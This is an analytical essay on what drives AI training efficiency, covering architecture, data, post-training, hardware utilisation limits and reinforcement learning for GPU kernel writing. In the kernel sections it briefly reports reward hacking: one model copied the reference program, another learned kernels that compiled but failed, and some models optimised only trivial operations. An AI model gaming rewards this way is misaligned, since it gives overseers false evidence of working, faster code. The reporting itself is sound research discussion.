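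Even the figure of 155 overstates progress after 2017, because nearly all of it comes from the one-time switch from LSTMs to Transformers. By this account, a researcher who already had a Transformer and never got a bigger computer would have gained very little from eight years of published architectural improvements. Davidson points out that a company would see little of this inflation if it compared each model with the one it trained a few months earlier, since both models share the same architecture and use similar amounts of compute.

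### Extrapolating from very small models

The experiments behind this account used at most about 10¹⁸ operations, and under 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs, but the conclusions concern models trained with 10²² or more. Over five orders of magnitude, an error of 0.05 in the exponent of f(C) changes the answer by a factor of 1.8. That is nearly as large as the revision, which halved the Transformer's estimated contribution after the team trained somewhat larger LSTMs and refitted the curves.

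The LSTMs may also have been less well tuned. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or change the exponent. Better settings have narrowed a similar gap between optimizers. Plain gradient descent seemed far worse than Adam for training Transformers until a 2025 study found settings that brought it close. Fitting exponents to small models can also mislead, and it partly caused the mistake that the Chinchilla correction fixed.

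Earlier evidence is mixed. Researchers who compared architectures for speech recognition in 2021 also found a larger exponent for Transformers than for LSTMs, but several studies of other tasks found that architecture hardly affected the exponent. For language, the finding that Transformers have the larger exponent seems fairly secure, because the gap between the two widened within the range Gundlach's team measured. The size of the gain in 2023 is much less certain because it is measured against an enormous hypothetical LSTM, much as some of the speedups in Sherry and Thompson's survey are measured against brute-force programs nobody would have run.

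Gundlach's team treated the gain from mixture-of-experts models as a constant factor of 2, but Forethought cites two studies that found gains increasing with compute. *Towards Greater Leverage* puts the gain at a factor of 7 for models trained with 10²² operations, while *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts* puts it at 20 with only 10²⁰. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, but both are well above 2. Replacing the factor of 2 with 7 would raise the revised total from 3,360 to about 11,800, just over half of the 22,000. However, some of this gain came after 2023, when developers learned to use more experts.

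If the higher estimates are right, scale-dependent gains matter even more than Gundlach suggests, and developers have found another big one since the Transformer, an architectural change whose value also grows with compute. That would be more encouraging for automated research than if a single discovery in 2017 had produced nearly all the gains.

### Better text

Gundlach's team didn't test the effect of training data, which some researchers think is the main reason training has become cheaper. The machine learning researcher Beren Millidge argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the part of AI progress that compute doesn't explain. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but they now choose a mix of text to develop the abilities they want. They also spend heavily on data. Surge AI, which sells training data, had more than $1 billion in yearly revenue by 2025.

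*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports a direct test. The researchers chose one open training recipe and one public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, which contained pages that Reddit users linked to, to UltraFineWeb, which was filtered by a trained classifier. They trained models on combinations of recipes and datasets with up to 10¹⁹ operations, used the same tokenizer for every model, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

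Six years of better text gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12, and six years of better recipes gave 3.7. Together, the newest text and recipe improved on the 2019 pair about 15-fold, or by a factor of 1.57 a year, which is less than the 44-fold gain that multiplying the two would give. In Gundlach's ablations, too, the combined gain was smaller than the separate gains suggest.

The gain from data is substantial, but it may not carry over to frontier models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from training on only the best text. A large model can learn from more text, and strict filtering would mean training it on the same pages dozens of times. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, concludes that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Another study, which Gundlach and colleagues cite, compared public datasets at 10²⁰ to 10²² operations.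 It claimed a tenfold gain for its own dataset, but most of the common web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another.

The results also depend on the choice of benchmark. Models trained on the Pile, a later collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than those trained on OpenWebText. The ten benchmarks consist mostly of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, so the models had little chance to use what they had learned from code or patents.

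The experiment probably underestimates the value of better training recipes. Many changes to architecture and initialisation matter because they prevent failures in large runs, while small runs would succeed without them. Gundlach and colleagues make the same point about normalisation and learning-rate schedules, some of which save little compute but make training more stable. Without them, developers might not have been able to use 10²⁵ operations to train a single model.

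Automated researchers could be well suited to improving training data. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, notes that an agent could test many of the kinds of improvements made to training text in the past by training models on different versions and comparing them. This approach is limited because most of the collections in the experiment are different selections from the same web crawl. Further progress would have to come increasingly from model-written text or new human work, and the experiment covered neither.

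Data and scale can both be part of the explanation. Ho leans towards data as the source of the most recent gains, because capabilities kept improving in a year when training compute grew little. But some of the estimates that show the fastest progress try to exclude models trained on the output of other models, which suggests that data doesn't explain all of it.

### Gains that pretraining loss misses

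Ablations and scaling curves of this kind measure pretraining loss, so they miss everything developers do to a model after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's December article, compares pretraining loss with a general capability index for several OpenAI models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are conventional chat models, while o1 and o3 learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering.

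| Model | Pretraining loss (approximate) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but scores 12 points below o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

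Few people outside the companies can say how much compute this saved. Ho and a colleague estimated in 2025 that the change to reasoning models improved results on science and mathematics benchmarks about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. Such models cost much more to run because they write long chains of reasoning before they answer, which offsets part of the saving in training. Anthropic once informally put the gain from post-training as a whole at 3 times a year, without explaining the figure.

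How well reinforcement learning works may also depend on scale. A program can only reward a correct solution if the model sometimes produces one, so a weak model learns little. Forethought reports that small models also stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. But nobody has published a comparison of reinforcement learning methods across many scales that yields a function like f(C), which would settle the matter.

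Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, attributes most of the earlier gains to data but makes a partial exception for recent years. He counts reinforcement learning as a real algorithmic breakthrough, although it worked partly because pretrained models had become good enough to earn some reward. He also points to DeepSeek's more compact form of attention and to Muon, an optimizer that has begun to replace AdamW. He thinks developers mostly scaled up models and data from 2022 to 2024.

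### Does Anthropic's recent progress fit the scale-driven account?

In his December 2026 article, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. He also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that this count includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). McCandlish added that outsiders have generally overestimated the compute used to train Claude, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026).

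This seems at first to contradict the idea that algorithmic gains come from scaling up. If a developer's training compute stays roughly the same, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM stays the same too, and it can't explain why this year's model is better than last year's. Even a tenfold increase in compute would raise the measured gain over an LSTM by a factor of only about 2.2 at the growth rate in Gundlach's first version, far less than the tenfold gain per year that Ho considers most likely. Something else must have improved, whether methods, data or both.

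The contradiction is weaker if some methods only work above a certain scale. Reinforcement learning on a model the size of GPT-2 would probably have been a waste of time. Once developers had trained models large enough to benefit from it, they could improve the method for several years without much larger models. The history up to 2023 would then be consistent with Anthropic's experience in 2026, because earlier growth in compute made new methods worthwhile and researchers have been developing them since.

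The statement is also consistent with more compute than it seems to suggest. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that "most" models could exclude the largest ones, and guesses that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models used more than 10²⁶ operations. If a company trains smaller models on the output of a larger one, the usual count for the smaller models excludes the compute used for the larger one. A limit on the size of one training run also doesn't limit the compute spent on experiments. McCandlish still describes computing power as an important foundation for AI research.

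It is also unclear how much of Kaplan's "algorithmic progress" consists of algorithms. Researchers commonly use the phrase for all gains that compute doesn't explain, including those from better text and better tasks for reinforcement learning. Anthropic's disclosure is good evidence that software has recently mattered more than the size of training runs, but it is weak evidence about which kind of software improvement mattered, because Anthropic has not published a breakdown like Gundlach's.

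*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the OpenAI pretraining losses that Kaplan was responding to. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. These figures also don't show whether compute, methods or data caused the faster decline. To show that, OpenAI would have to publish the compute used for each model, or train a model with this year's recipe at last year's scale and report the loss.

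## How much can systems work add before it reaches a ceiling?

On a fixed set of chips, systems work can make an efficient training run at most a few times faster. Researchers comparing the original training of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with modern reruns estimate systems gains of anywhere from about 2-fold to more than 20-fold. The estimates differ mostly because some start from a less efficient program than others. Frontier companies already run efficient code, so the lower estimates better indicate what agents could add there.

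### The roofline model

FLOP utilisation can't exceed 100%, and many kernels have a much lower limit, because a chip can only process numbers as fast as its memory delivers them. The roofline model expresses both limits in one formula:

attainable rate = the smaller of (peak rate) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a kernel performs for each byte it moves to or from main memory. The roofline model is named after the shape of its graph of maximum speed against arithmetic intensity, which slopes upwards while memory is the limit and is flat once arithmetic is the limit.

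A chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and move 3 trillion bytes a second can reach its peak arithmetic rate only if the kernel performs at least 333 operations per byte moved. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes 137 billion operations. If each number takes up two bytes, reading both matrices and writing the result moves 101 million bytes. The kernel therefore performs 1,365 operations per byte, so it is limited by arithmetic speed rather than memory speed and needs at least 0.137 milliseconds.

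Adding the same two matrices moves as many bytes as multiplying them but takes only 17 million operations, one for every six bytes. Moving those bytes to and from memory takes at least 0.034 milliseconds, which limits the kernel to 0.05% of the chip's peak. The addition takes a quarter as long as the multiplication, although it involves about 8,000 times fewer operations.

Better code for the addition can't beat that limit, but an engineer can sometimes avoid part of the memory traffic by fusing two kernels into one. Suppose the next step applies an activation function to every sum. Two separate kernels move five matrices' worth of numbers, three for the addition and two for the activation. A fused kernel moves only three, because it never writes out the sums and reads them back, so it can be 1.67 times faster. FlashAttention reduces memory traffic in the same way.

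Memory is a tighter limit when a model generates text. To produce one token of a single reply, the chip loads every parameter (two bytes) and uses it for two operations, so it can reach only 0.3% of its peak. Generating 100 replies at once uses each loaded parameter 100 times and raises the limit to about 30%. Models generate a lot of text during reinforcement learning, so utilisation there is probably much lower than in pretraining. Gundlach says in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that major utilisation problems remain in this kind of training. Agents may find more room for systems gains there than in pretraining.

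### Amdahl's law

Even a very large speedup of one kernel may do little for the whole run. Suppose a run takes time T, and a kernel accounts for a share p of it. If the kernel becomes s times faster, its part of the run shrinks from pT to pT/s, while the rest still takes (1 − p)T. Dividing the old time by the new one gives Amdahl's law:

speedup of the whole run = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a kernel takes 20% of a run's time, doubling its speed makes the whole run 1 / (0.8 + 0.1) = 1.11 times as fast. Doubling it again speeds up the run by only another 6%, because the kernel now takes a smaller share of the time.

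| Kernel's share of the run | Kernel 2× faster | Kernel 10× faster | Kernel takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5 |

A report that an agent made a kernel ten times faster is hard to interpret unless it also includes the kernel's share of the total running time. If the kernel takes 5% of that time, the whole run becomes only about 5% faster.

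### How far shorter numbers can go

Shorter number formats raise a chip's peak speed, but whole training runs speed up by less than the chip's specifications suggest. The PyTorch project compared two runs of 2,500 steps. The run with 16-bit numbers took 31 hours and 19 minutes. The run with mostly 8-bit numbers took 24 hours, so it was 1.3 times as fast, and it ended with a slightly lower loss.

NVIDIA advertises up to twice the speed for matrix multiplications in an 8-bit format on its Blackwell chips. That is a different setup, but the two figures could be consistent under Amdahl's law, since doubling the speed of multiplications that take 47% of a run would make the whole run 1.3 times faster.

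Byrnes points out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that a number can't be shorter than one bit. Starting from 16 bits, engineers can halve the length at most four times. If each halving doubled the speed, the total speedup would be 16-fold, but coarse rounding would probably ruin the training long before numbers reached one bit.

These limits put the maximum gain at roughly a factor of 10 for a company that trains with 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation. To reach it, the company would have to move to 4-bit numbers and 100% utilisation without losing any quality. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, which is near the low end of the usual estimates, a factor of 10 equals about two years of progress. In a more realistic case, the company already uses 8-bit numbers, raises utilisation from 40% to 60%, and gets another factor of 1.3 from 4-bit numbers. That is a total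 gain of about a factor of 2, or roughly seven months of progress.

### Utilisation in large training runs

*I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a comment replying to Byrnes, collects published figures for training runs since 2019. Claude drafted most of it, and its human author revised it many times.

| Training run | Year | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 2019 | 1 V100 | 30% |
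| PaLM | 2022 | 6,000 TPU v4s | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 16,000 H100s | 38–43% |
| MegaScale | 2024 | 12,000 GPUs | 55% |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | 32,000 H100s | 39% |

The highest figure is less than twice the lowest, and there is no clear upward trend. The runs aren't strictly comparable. Megatron-LM's figure is for a single chip, which didn't have to exchange data with any others. Meta trained Llama 4 with 8-bit numbers, but its figure is relative to the H100's peak for 16-bit numbers, which is half as high. Relative to the 8-bit peak, utilisation was about 20%.

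Utilisation can stay steady even when engineers do a great deal of work to raise it, because new chips and larger clusters keep lowering it. Suppose a new chip performs arithmetic three times as fast as the one in the roofline example but has only twice the memory bandwidth. A kernel now needs 500 operations per byte to reach the peak, instead of 333. A kernel that performs 400 operations per byte could run at full speed on the old chip but reaches at most 80% of the peak on the new one. Engineers would have to rewrite it to get back to the old percentage.

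Larger clusters have a similar effect. A training step might take 8 seconds of arithmetic followed by 2 seconds of communication between chips, so the chips compute for 80% of the time. With twice as many chips, the arithmetic takes 4 seconds, but if the communication still takes 2, the share falls to 67%. Engineers must halve the communication time to bring it back to 80%. Byrnes compares this to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place.

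Some models would be impractical to train without systems work. Byrnes notes that the original Transformer would have needed so much memory for long texts that utilisation would have fallen almost to zero. A 2019 change to attention reduced the memory needed but made the model somewhat worse, and later versions recovered most of the lost quality. Gundlach thinks much of the value of systems work comes from making larger models possible, which a comparison of costs at a fixed model size would not capture.

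If a company stopped buying chips, its engineers would no longer have to recover the utilisation lost in each move to new hardware. The same effort would then raise utilisation, and they would approach the ceiling sooner.

### What reruns of GPT-2 show

GPT-2 is useful for measuring systems gains because researchers have retrained it repeatedly and published the resources required. METR cites two analyses of progress since 2019. Whitfill estimates that training has become 707 times faster on fixed hardware, while Gundlach finds that the cost has fallen about 75-fold. Both estimate that the efficiency of the operations themselves improved by a factor of about 1.6 or 1.7 a year.

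Over seven years, a gain of 1.6× a year compounds to 27×, and 1.7× a year to 41×. Dividing the 707-fold speedup by each of these leaves a factor of 17–26 for throughput, the number of operations the hardware completes per second. Throughput would account for nearly half of the doublings in speed. If the modern program reaches 50% utilisation, the old one would have used 2–3% of the same chip's peak.

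Gundlach's 75-fold reduction can't be compared directly with Whitfill's 707, because it also includes cheaper hardware and ends in 2024. That year Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, trained a model equivalent to the largest GPT-2 for $672. Gundlach divides the difference in cost as follows.

| Source of saving | Factor | Cost afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Original training in 2019 | – | $50,000 |
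| Cheaper arithmetic | 11 | $4,545 |
| Fewer operations, mainly from better use of data | 3 | $1,515 |
| Everything else, attributed to systems gains | 2.25 | $672 |

The factor of 11 for hardware is probably too high. Gundlach uses the H100's peak speed for 8-bit numbers, 1,979 trillion operations a second, but Karpathy's program trained with 16-bit numbers, for which the peak is half as high. With that correction, hardware accounts for a factor of 5.5 and systems work for about 4.5. Gundlach warns that the inputs could be off by a factor of four, mainly because OpenAI never said how many passes it made through GPT-2's training text. The gain from systems work could therefore be anywhere from negligible to about 18-fold.

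The top of that range just reaches the 17–26 implied by Whitfill's figures, but Gundlach's central estimate is far lower, even after the correction. The most likely explanation is that the two use different baselines. Gundlach starts from what OpenAI paid to run its code on Google's TPUs, the chips it was written for. Another commenter on Byrnes's essay says that TPUs reach about 95% of their peak on a plain matrix multiplication, compared with about 60% for modern GPUs. Whitfill holds the hardware fixed and includes gains from 16-bit numbers and FlashAttention. If that hardware is a modern GPU, a program without either would leave most of the chip idle, so even code that was good in 2019 would run inefficiently on it.

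A more recent comparison uses nanochat, Karpathy's open program for training small chat models. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's calculation that OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 on 32 TPUs for a week, while nanochat scores higher on a set of 22 tests for about $73 in three hours on eight H100s. Byrnes suggests a possible breakdown of this 600-fold cost reduction.

| Source of saving | Factor | Share of doublings |
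|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 25% |
| Systems gains | 2.5 | 14% |
| Better data | 8 | 33% |

Byrnes offers this only as a plausibility check and didn't test it experimentally. The hardware factor holds up well. At the roughly $3 an hour that Karpathy paid for each H100, a dollar bought about 6.3 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as it did in 2019. The other three factors are harder to separate. Someone could test them by, for example, training a model with GPT-2's original recipe on nanochat's data, then adding the other changes one at a time.

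### Careless code and frontier code

Early code often contains waste that takes very little skill to remove. In PyTorch's *Accelerating Large Language Models*, Karpathy describes his most dramatic improvement to nanoGPT, another small training program. Increasing the vocabulary from 50,257 entries to 50,304, a multiple of 64, made the program run about 25% faster. The extra entries are unused, but the GPU multiplies matrices faster when their dimensions divide evenly into the blocks it works in.

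Byrnes guesses that systems work could speed up a fixed setup by a factor of about 20 if the baseline is an early, slapdash program. Many months later, after engineers have made the easy improvements, the remaining speedup might be a factor of 3. The commenter who collected the utilisation figures argued for about 2 instead of 20, but those figures come from large runs by experienced teams, so they don't contradict Byrnes's guess about a poor first version.

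Systems work adds much less when the starting code is already efficient. Gundlach also analysed the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model quickly, which started from Karpathy's optimised 2024 code. Training became about 30 times faster in under two years, but systems work contributed a factor of only about 1.1.

An agent's speedup on an ordinary research program may therefore be weak evidence of what it could do for a frontier training run. The speedup could still help the researchers who use that program. Companies run many small experiments on code that nobody has had time to optimise, and a threefold speedup there would let them run three times as many.

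### Are systems gains counted twice?

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defines a "compute multiplier" as an innovation that lowers the cost of reaching a given ability. It can be a change to the model's architecture or a more efficient way of running the model on the hardware. With a multiplier of 2, a company can get the same score on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million. Amodei says frontier companies regularly find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes 2, and occasionally 10, and he guesses that together they lower the cost about fourfold each year.

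Byrnes finds Amodei's estimate of a fourfold gain each year hard to believe. Over seven years, that would multiply to a factor of about 16,000, and even a cautious reading of Amodei's words implies at least 3,000. Apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, Byrnes credits better learning algorithms with a factor of perhaps 10 since 2018. That leaves a factor of 300 to explain, which is far more than systems work could supply, because it has a ceiling. He suspects Amodei is counting some systems gains that are already included in the growth of compute.

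Suppose a company doubles its number of chips, but network delays reduce utilisation from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then bring utilisation back to 60%, so the cluster performs twice as many operations as it did before the new chips were added. If the company records a doubling of compute and also credits its engineers with a multiplier of 1.5, the product is 3, which overstates the gain by half. Without the engineers' work, the extra chips would have given a factor of only 1.33, so the company can credit the engineers with 1.5 only if it credits the chips with 1.33.

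Commenters on the essay offered other explanations. One said Amodei was describing the current rate, which may be much higher than the average since 2018 because companies employ more researchers and get some help from AI. Byrnes doubted that the difference was large, because more easy improvements remained in 2020. Another commenter had assumed that compute multipliers included better data. Byrnes replied that Amodei's wording doesn't suggest this, but accepted that better data may account for some of the multipliers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* treats Amodei's figure as support for rapid software progress and doesn't discuss double counting.

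Amodei's own use of the number is defensible because he measures progress in dollars, so systems gains and cheaper chips both count. Just before he gives his guess of 4, he mentions that an earlier estimate of 1.68 times a year left out "efficiency and hardware". If the 4 includes both, removing hardware that improves by 30% a year leaves about 3.1. He uses the 4 to argue that DeepSeek's low training cost was on trend. Costs had been falling about fourfold a year and DeepSeek-V3 was perhaps half as good on the scaling curve, so he would have expected it to cost about an eighth as much as American models from a year earlier.

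A forecaster who multiplies the same factor of 4 by growth in training compute, measured in operations, would be double counting, because that growth already includes the new chips and the work of keeping them busy. A forecast that assumes a fixed stock of chips has to exclude the hardware part of the 4, and the systems part can continue only until the code reaches its limits.

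## Why are faster kernels easier to train for and to test than new methods?

Kernel tuning and other systems work can produce only a limited speedup, but reinforcement learning suits this work much better than it suits developing new methods. A program can check and time a kernel within minutes, at the size engineers will use, so a model can learn from hundreds or thousands of scored attempts per GPU per day. Testing a new training method takes hours to weeks, and results from a quicker test on a small model may not hold for a large one. When researchers trained a model on the measured results of its own research ideas, its ideas improved on average, but its best ideas did not.

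### One step of reinforcement learning

Language models see few good kernels in pretraining, partly because companies keep most of theirs private. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) compares a collection of about 18,000 examples in Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels, with one of 96 million Python samples. Reinforcement learning gets around the shortage because it needs only tasks and a program to score the answers.

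*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella et al., 2025) describes a typical training step for a 32-billion-parameter model, also called Kevin, that was trained to write kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's lower-level language. Each task supplies a reference program, and the model's kernel has to produce the same output and, ideally, run faster.

1. The model writes several kernels for the same task. Kevin's training used 16 at a time.
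2. A program compiles each kernel, runs it on random inputs and compares its output with the reference program's.
3. If the outputs match, the program times the kernel. A correct kernel scores 0.3 plus its speedup, and any other kernel scores 0.
4. The program subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the kernel's advantage.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that kernels with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

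This procedure is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In the following example, the model writes eight kernels and the reference program takes 10 milliseconds.

| Sample | Result | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Does not compile | 0 | −0.55 | −0.68 |
| 4–5 | Wrong output | 0 | −0.55 | −0.68 |
| 6 | Correct, 20 ms | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 7 | Correct, 10 ms | 1.3 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
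| 8 | Correct, 5 ms | 2.3 | 1.75 | 2.17 |

The fastest kernel's advantage is seven times as large as sample 6's. Sample 6 is slower than the reference program, but training still makes it more likely because most of the group failed. Once most of the model's kernels work, the mean reward rises and a kernel that slow gets a negative advantage.

If all eight kernels fail, every score is 0, the mean is 0, and so is every advantage. The model learns nothing from the group. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the chance that a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures, when each attempt succeeds with probability p:

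chance of a learning signal = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

If half of all attempts succeed, 99% of groups of eight give a signal. At one success in a hundred, about 8% do, and at one in ten thousand, only one group in 1,250. (The formula is for pass-or-fail scores. When speed counts too, a group of eight correct kernels still gives a signal, because some are faster than others.)

Training can reinforce an invention only after the model produces it by chance. A rare success then gets strong reinforcement. In an example from *NGRPO* (2025), one correct answer among eight has an advantage of 2.47, and each failure has −0.35.

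The starting model therefore has to write some working kernels already. Baronio and colleagues first tried a 7-billion-parameter model, but it failed to learn and copied the reference program, a simple form of reward hacking. They switched to QwQ-32B, which produced a correct kernel for 56% of the test tasks. Training raised that to 82%, and the average speedup over the reference rose from 0.53x to 1.10x. These figures count the best result from 16 attempts, each with eight rounds of revision. Tehrani and colleagues found that smaller open models soon stopped improving, so they trained GPT-5.

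Training can also give some credit for failures. Kevin's training let the model revise each kernel over four turns, and each turn's reward was its own score plus 0.4 times the next score, 0.16 times the one after that, and so on. If a first draft fails and the revisions score 0.8 and 2.3, the draft earns 0.32 + 0.37 = 0.69. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) describes a simpler approach that gives 0.4 points to any kernel that compiles. When Baronio and colleagues tried something similar, the model learned to write kernels that compiled but didn't necessarily work.

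### Why training favours safe kernels

Even with frequent feedback, reinforcement learning tends to produce small, reliable gains. In *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the share of a model's kernels that were correct and at least as fast as the reference rose steadily during training, but the share that were at least 1.2 times as fast levelled off after about 100 steps. The model often wrote a kernel for a trivial operation, such as a sum, and left the slow operations unchanged. Liu and colleagues call this "lazy optimization" and reduced it by giving extra reward to kernels that dealt with the slowest parts of the program.

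Developers also limit the reward for very large speedups, because a timing error can look like one. Liu and colleagues count any speedup above 3 as 3. Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CUDA Agent*, give a correct kernel 1, 2 or 3 points, with 3 for beating both PyTorch's standard mode and its compiler by more than 5%, so a kernel that runs ten times as fast earns no more than one that runs 6% faster. The model they trained with these grades wrote kernels that ran on average 2.11 times as fast as the compiler's, compared with 1.25 times when the reward was the raw speedup.

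Kernel training can reward a better algorithm. One task in *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is to multiply a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere off the diagonal, by an ordinary matrix. For an N × N diagonal matrix and an N × M ordinary matrix, the reference program fills in the zeros and does a full multiplication, which takes on the order of N²M operations. The trained model's version multiplies each row by a single number, which takes NM operations, and it ran 64 times faster. This shortcut is well known, and Dai and colleagues object that Li's team trained and tested on the same tasks. The example still shows that a speed reward can favour doing less arithmetic.

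It worked because the shortcut gives the same output as the reference program. Most new training methods produce a different model, so a program can't check them by comparing outputs. Somebody has to train the model and measure how good it is.

### How many attempts can one GPU test in a day?

*GPU Forecasters* (Khan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluating a kernel takes about 20 seconds in Triton and 153 seconds in CUDA. The kernel usually runs in milliseconds, so most of that time is spent compiling it, checking its output and timing it repeatedly. Li and colleagues ran each candidate for 30 minutes because the timings were so noisy.

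The table compares these figures with estimates for training methods. The row for 124 million parameters uses the test from a study by Si and colleagues (described below), which takes 25 minutes on eight GPUs. The last row assumes a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 55 billion tokens of text, with the same chips and 40% utilisation as the earlier examples.

| Test | GPU time per scored attempt | Attempts per GPU-day |
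|---|---|---|
| Triton kernel | 20 seconds | 4,300 |
| CUDA kernel | 153 seconds | 560 |
| CUDA kernel, 30 minutes of timing | 30 minutes | 48 |
| Training method, 124 million parameters | 3.3 hours | 7 |
| The same, with three seeds | 10 hours | 2.4 |
| Training method, 3 billion parameters, three seeds | 87 days | 0.01 |

A seed sets the random choices in a training run, such as the initial parameters. Two runs of the same program with different seeds end with slightly different losses, so researchers repeat a run to tell a small improvement from luck. Repeating a kernel test takes much less compute and may hardly be necessary. *KernelShift* (2026), a benchmark that includes kernels for Amazon's Graviton4 processor, reports that a kernel's measured speedup typically changes by about 1% when the measurement is repeated.

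Khan and colleagues cite one search for a faster kernel that used 25,600 GPU evaluations. At 20 seconds each, those evaluations take about six GPU-days. Testing 25,600 training methods would take almost ten GPU-years on the 124-million-parameter model, and about 6,000 GPU-years on the larger model with three seeds. More GPUs would shorten the wait but wouldn't reduce the total GPU time.

Engineers can also test a kernel on inputs as large as those it will handle in use. Baronio and colleagues warn that their speedups apply only to the input sizes and H200 GPUs they used, but an engineer who needs another size can repeat the test in minutes. Testing a pretraining method at full scale, by contrast, means paying for a frontier training run.

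Evaluation already limits kernel search, since models can write candidates up to ten times as fast as the GPUs can evaluate them. Khan and colleagues therefore had language models predict which candidates would be fastest. When a small open model chose the top 1% to run on a GPU, the best of those was within 30% of the fastest candidate overall. Predicting results this way would save far more time on training methods, but collecting the data to develop and test the predictor would take much more GPU time. Khan's team measured 12,388 kernels in 600 GPU-hours, while the same number of results from the 124-million-parameter test would take about 41,000 GPU-hours.

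### Training a model on the results of its own ideas

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to use the same kind of reinforcement learning to train a model to have better research ideas. A language model proposes an idea in plain words, a coding model turns it into a program, and a cluster runs the program and returns a score.

The experiments used two research problems. One was to improve the pretraining of a 124-million-parameter model, in a task adapted from the NanoGPT speedrun. The score was 1 divided by the loss after 25 minutes of training, so a lower loss gave a higher score. The other was to improve a GRPO program that teaches a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems, and the score was the model's accuracy. An idea scored zero if its code failed.

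Si and colleagues then trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, on these scores. They used groups of 256 ideas for mathematics and 128 for pretraining, and each pretraining group used 1,024 GPUs at once.

| | Pretraining score | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average idea, before training | 0.194 | 25.3% |
| Average idea, after training | 0.246 | 34.3% |
| Baseline program, unchanged | 0.307 | 48.0% |
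| Trend in the best idea per round | None | None |

The average idea improved on both problems but still scored worse than the unchanged program, partly because failed ideas count as zero. The score of the best idea in each round fluctuated without improving. The pretraining experiment ran for 68 rounds, covered about 8,700 ideas, and used up to 1,200 GPU-days. The same GPU time would have been enough to evaluate about 5 million Triton kernels.

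The model had learned to favour simple, safe ideas. At the start, 51 of its 128 pretraining ideas either swapped one common form of normalisation for another or averaged parameters over recent training steps. By the end, 119 did. Its reasoning before each idea also became shorter. Ideas that followed long reasoning had failed more often, probably because they were more complicated, so training discouraged them. Si and colleagues briefly tried rewarding longer reasoning and penalising similar ideas, without clear gains.

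The pretraining score made caution especially attractive. The lowest loss in the study was 3.141, compared with 3.255 for the baseline. That improvement raises the score only from 0.307 to 0.318, while a crash scores zero. An idea that good would have to run successfully more than 96% of the time to beat a harmless change on average. Under Kevin's scoring rule, by contrast, a risky attempt to double a kernel's speed beats a safe copy if it works 57% of the time. A score based on improvement over the baseline might therefore have produced bolder ideas, so the study is stronger evidence against reinforcement learning with this scoring rule than against reinforcement learning for research in general.

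Evolutionary search worked much better, and it left the models' parameters unchanged. In each of ten rounds, the model saw earlier ideas with their scores. It then wrote variants of the ideas that had beaten the baseline, along with new ideas unlike the earlier ones, and the share of variants grew over time. The best pretraining program reached a target loss in 19.7 minutes instead of 35.9, though the human record was 2.1 minutes. On mathematics, the best accuracy was 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% that the best student reached in a Stanford course with the same assignment.

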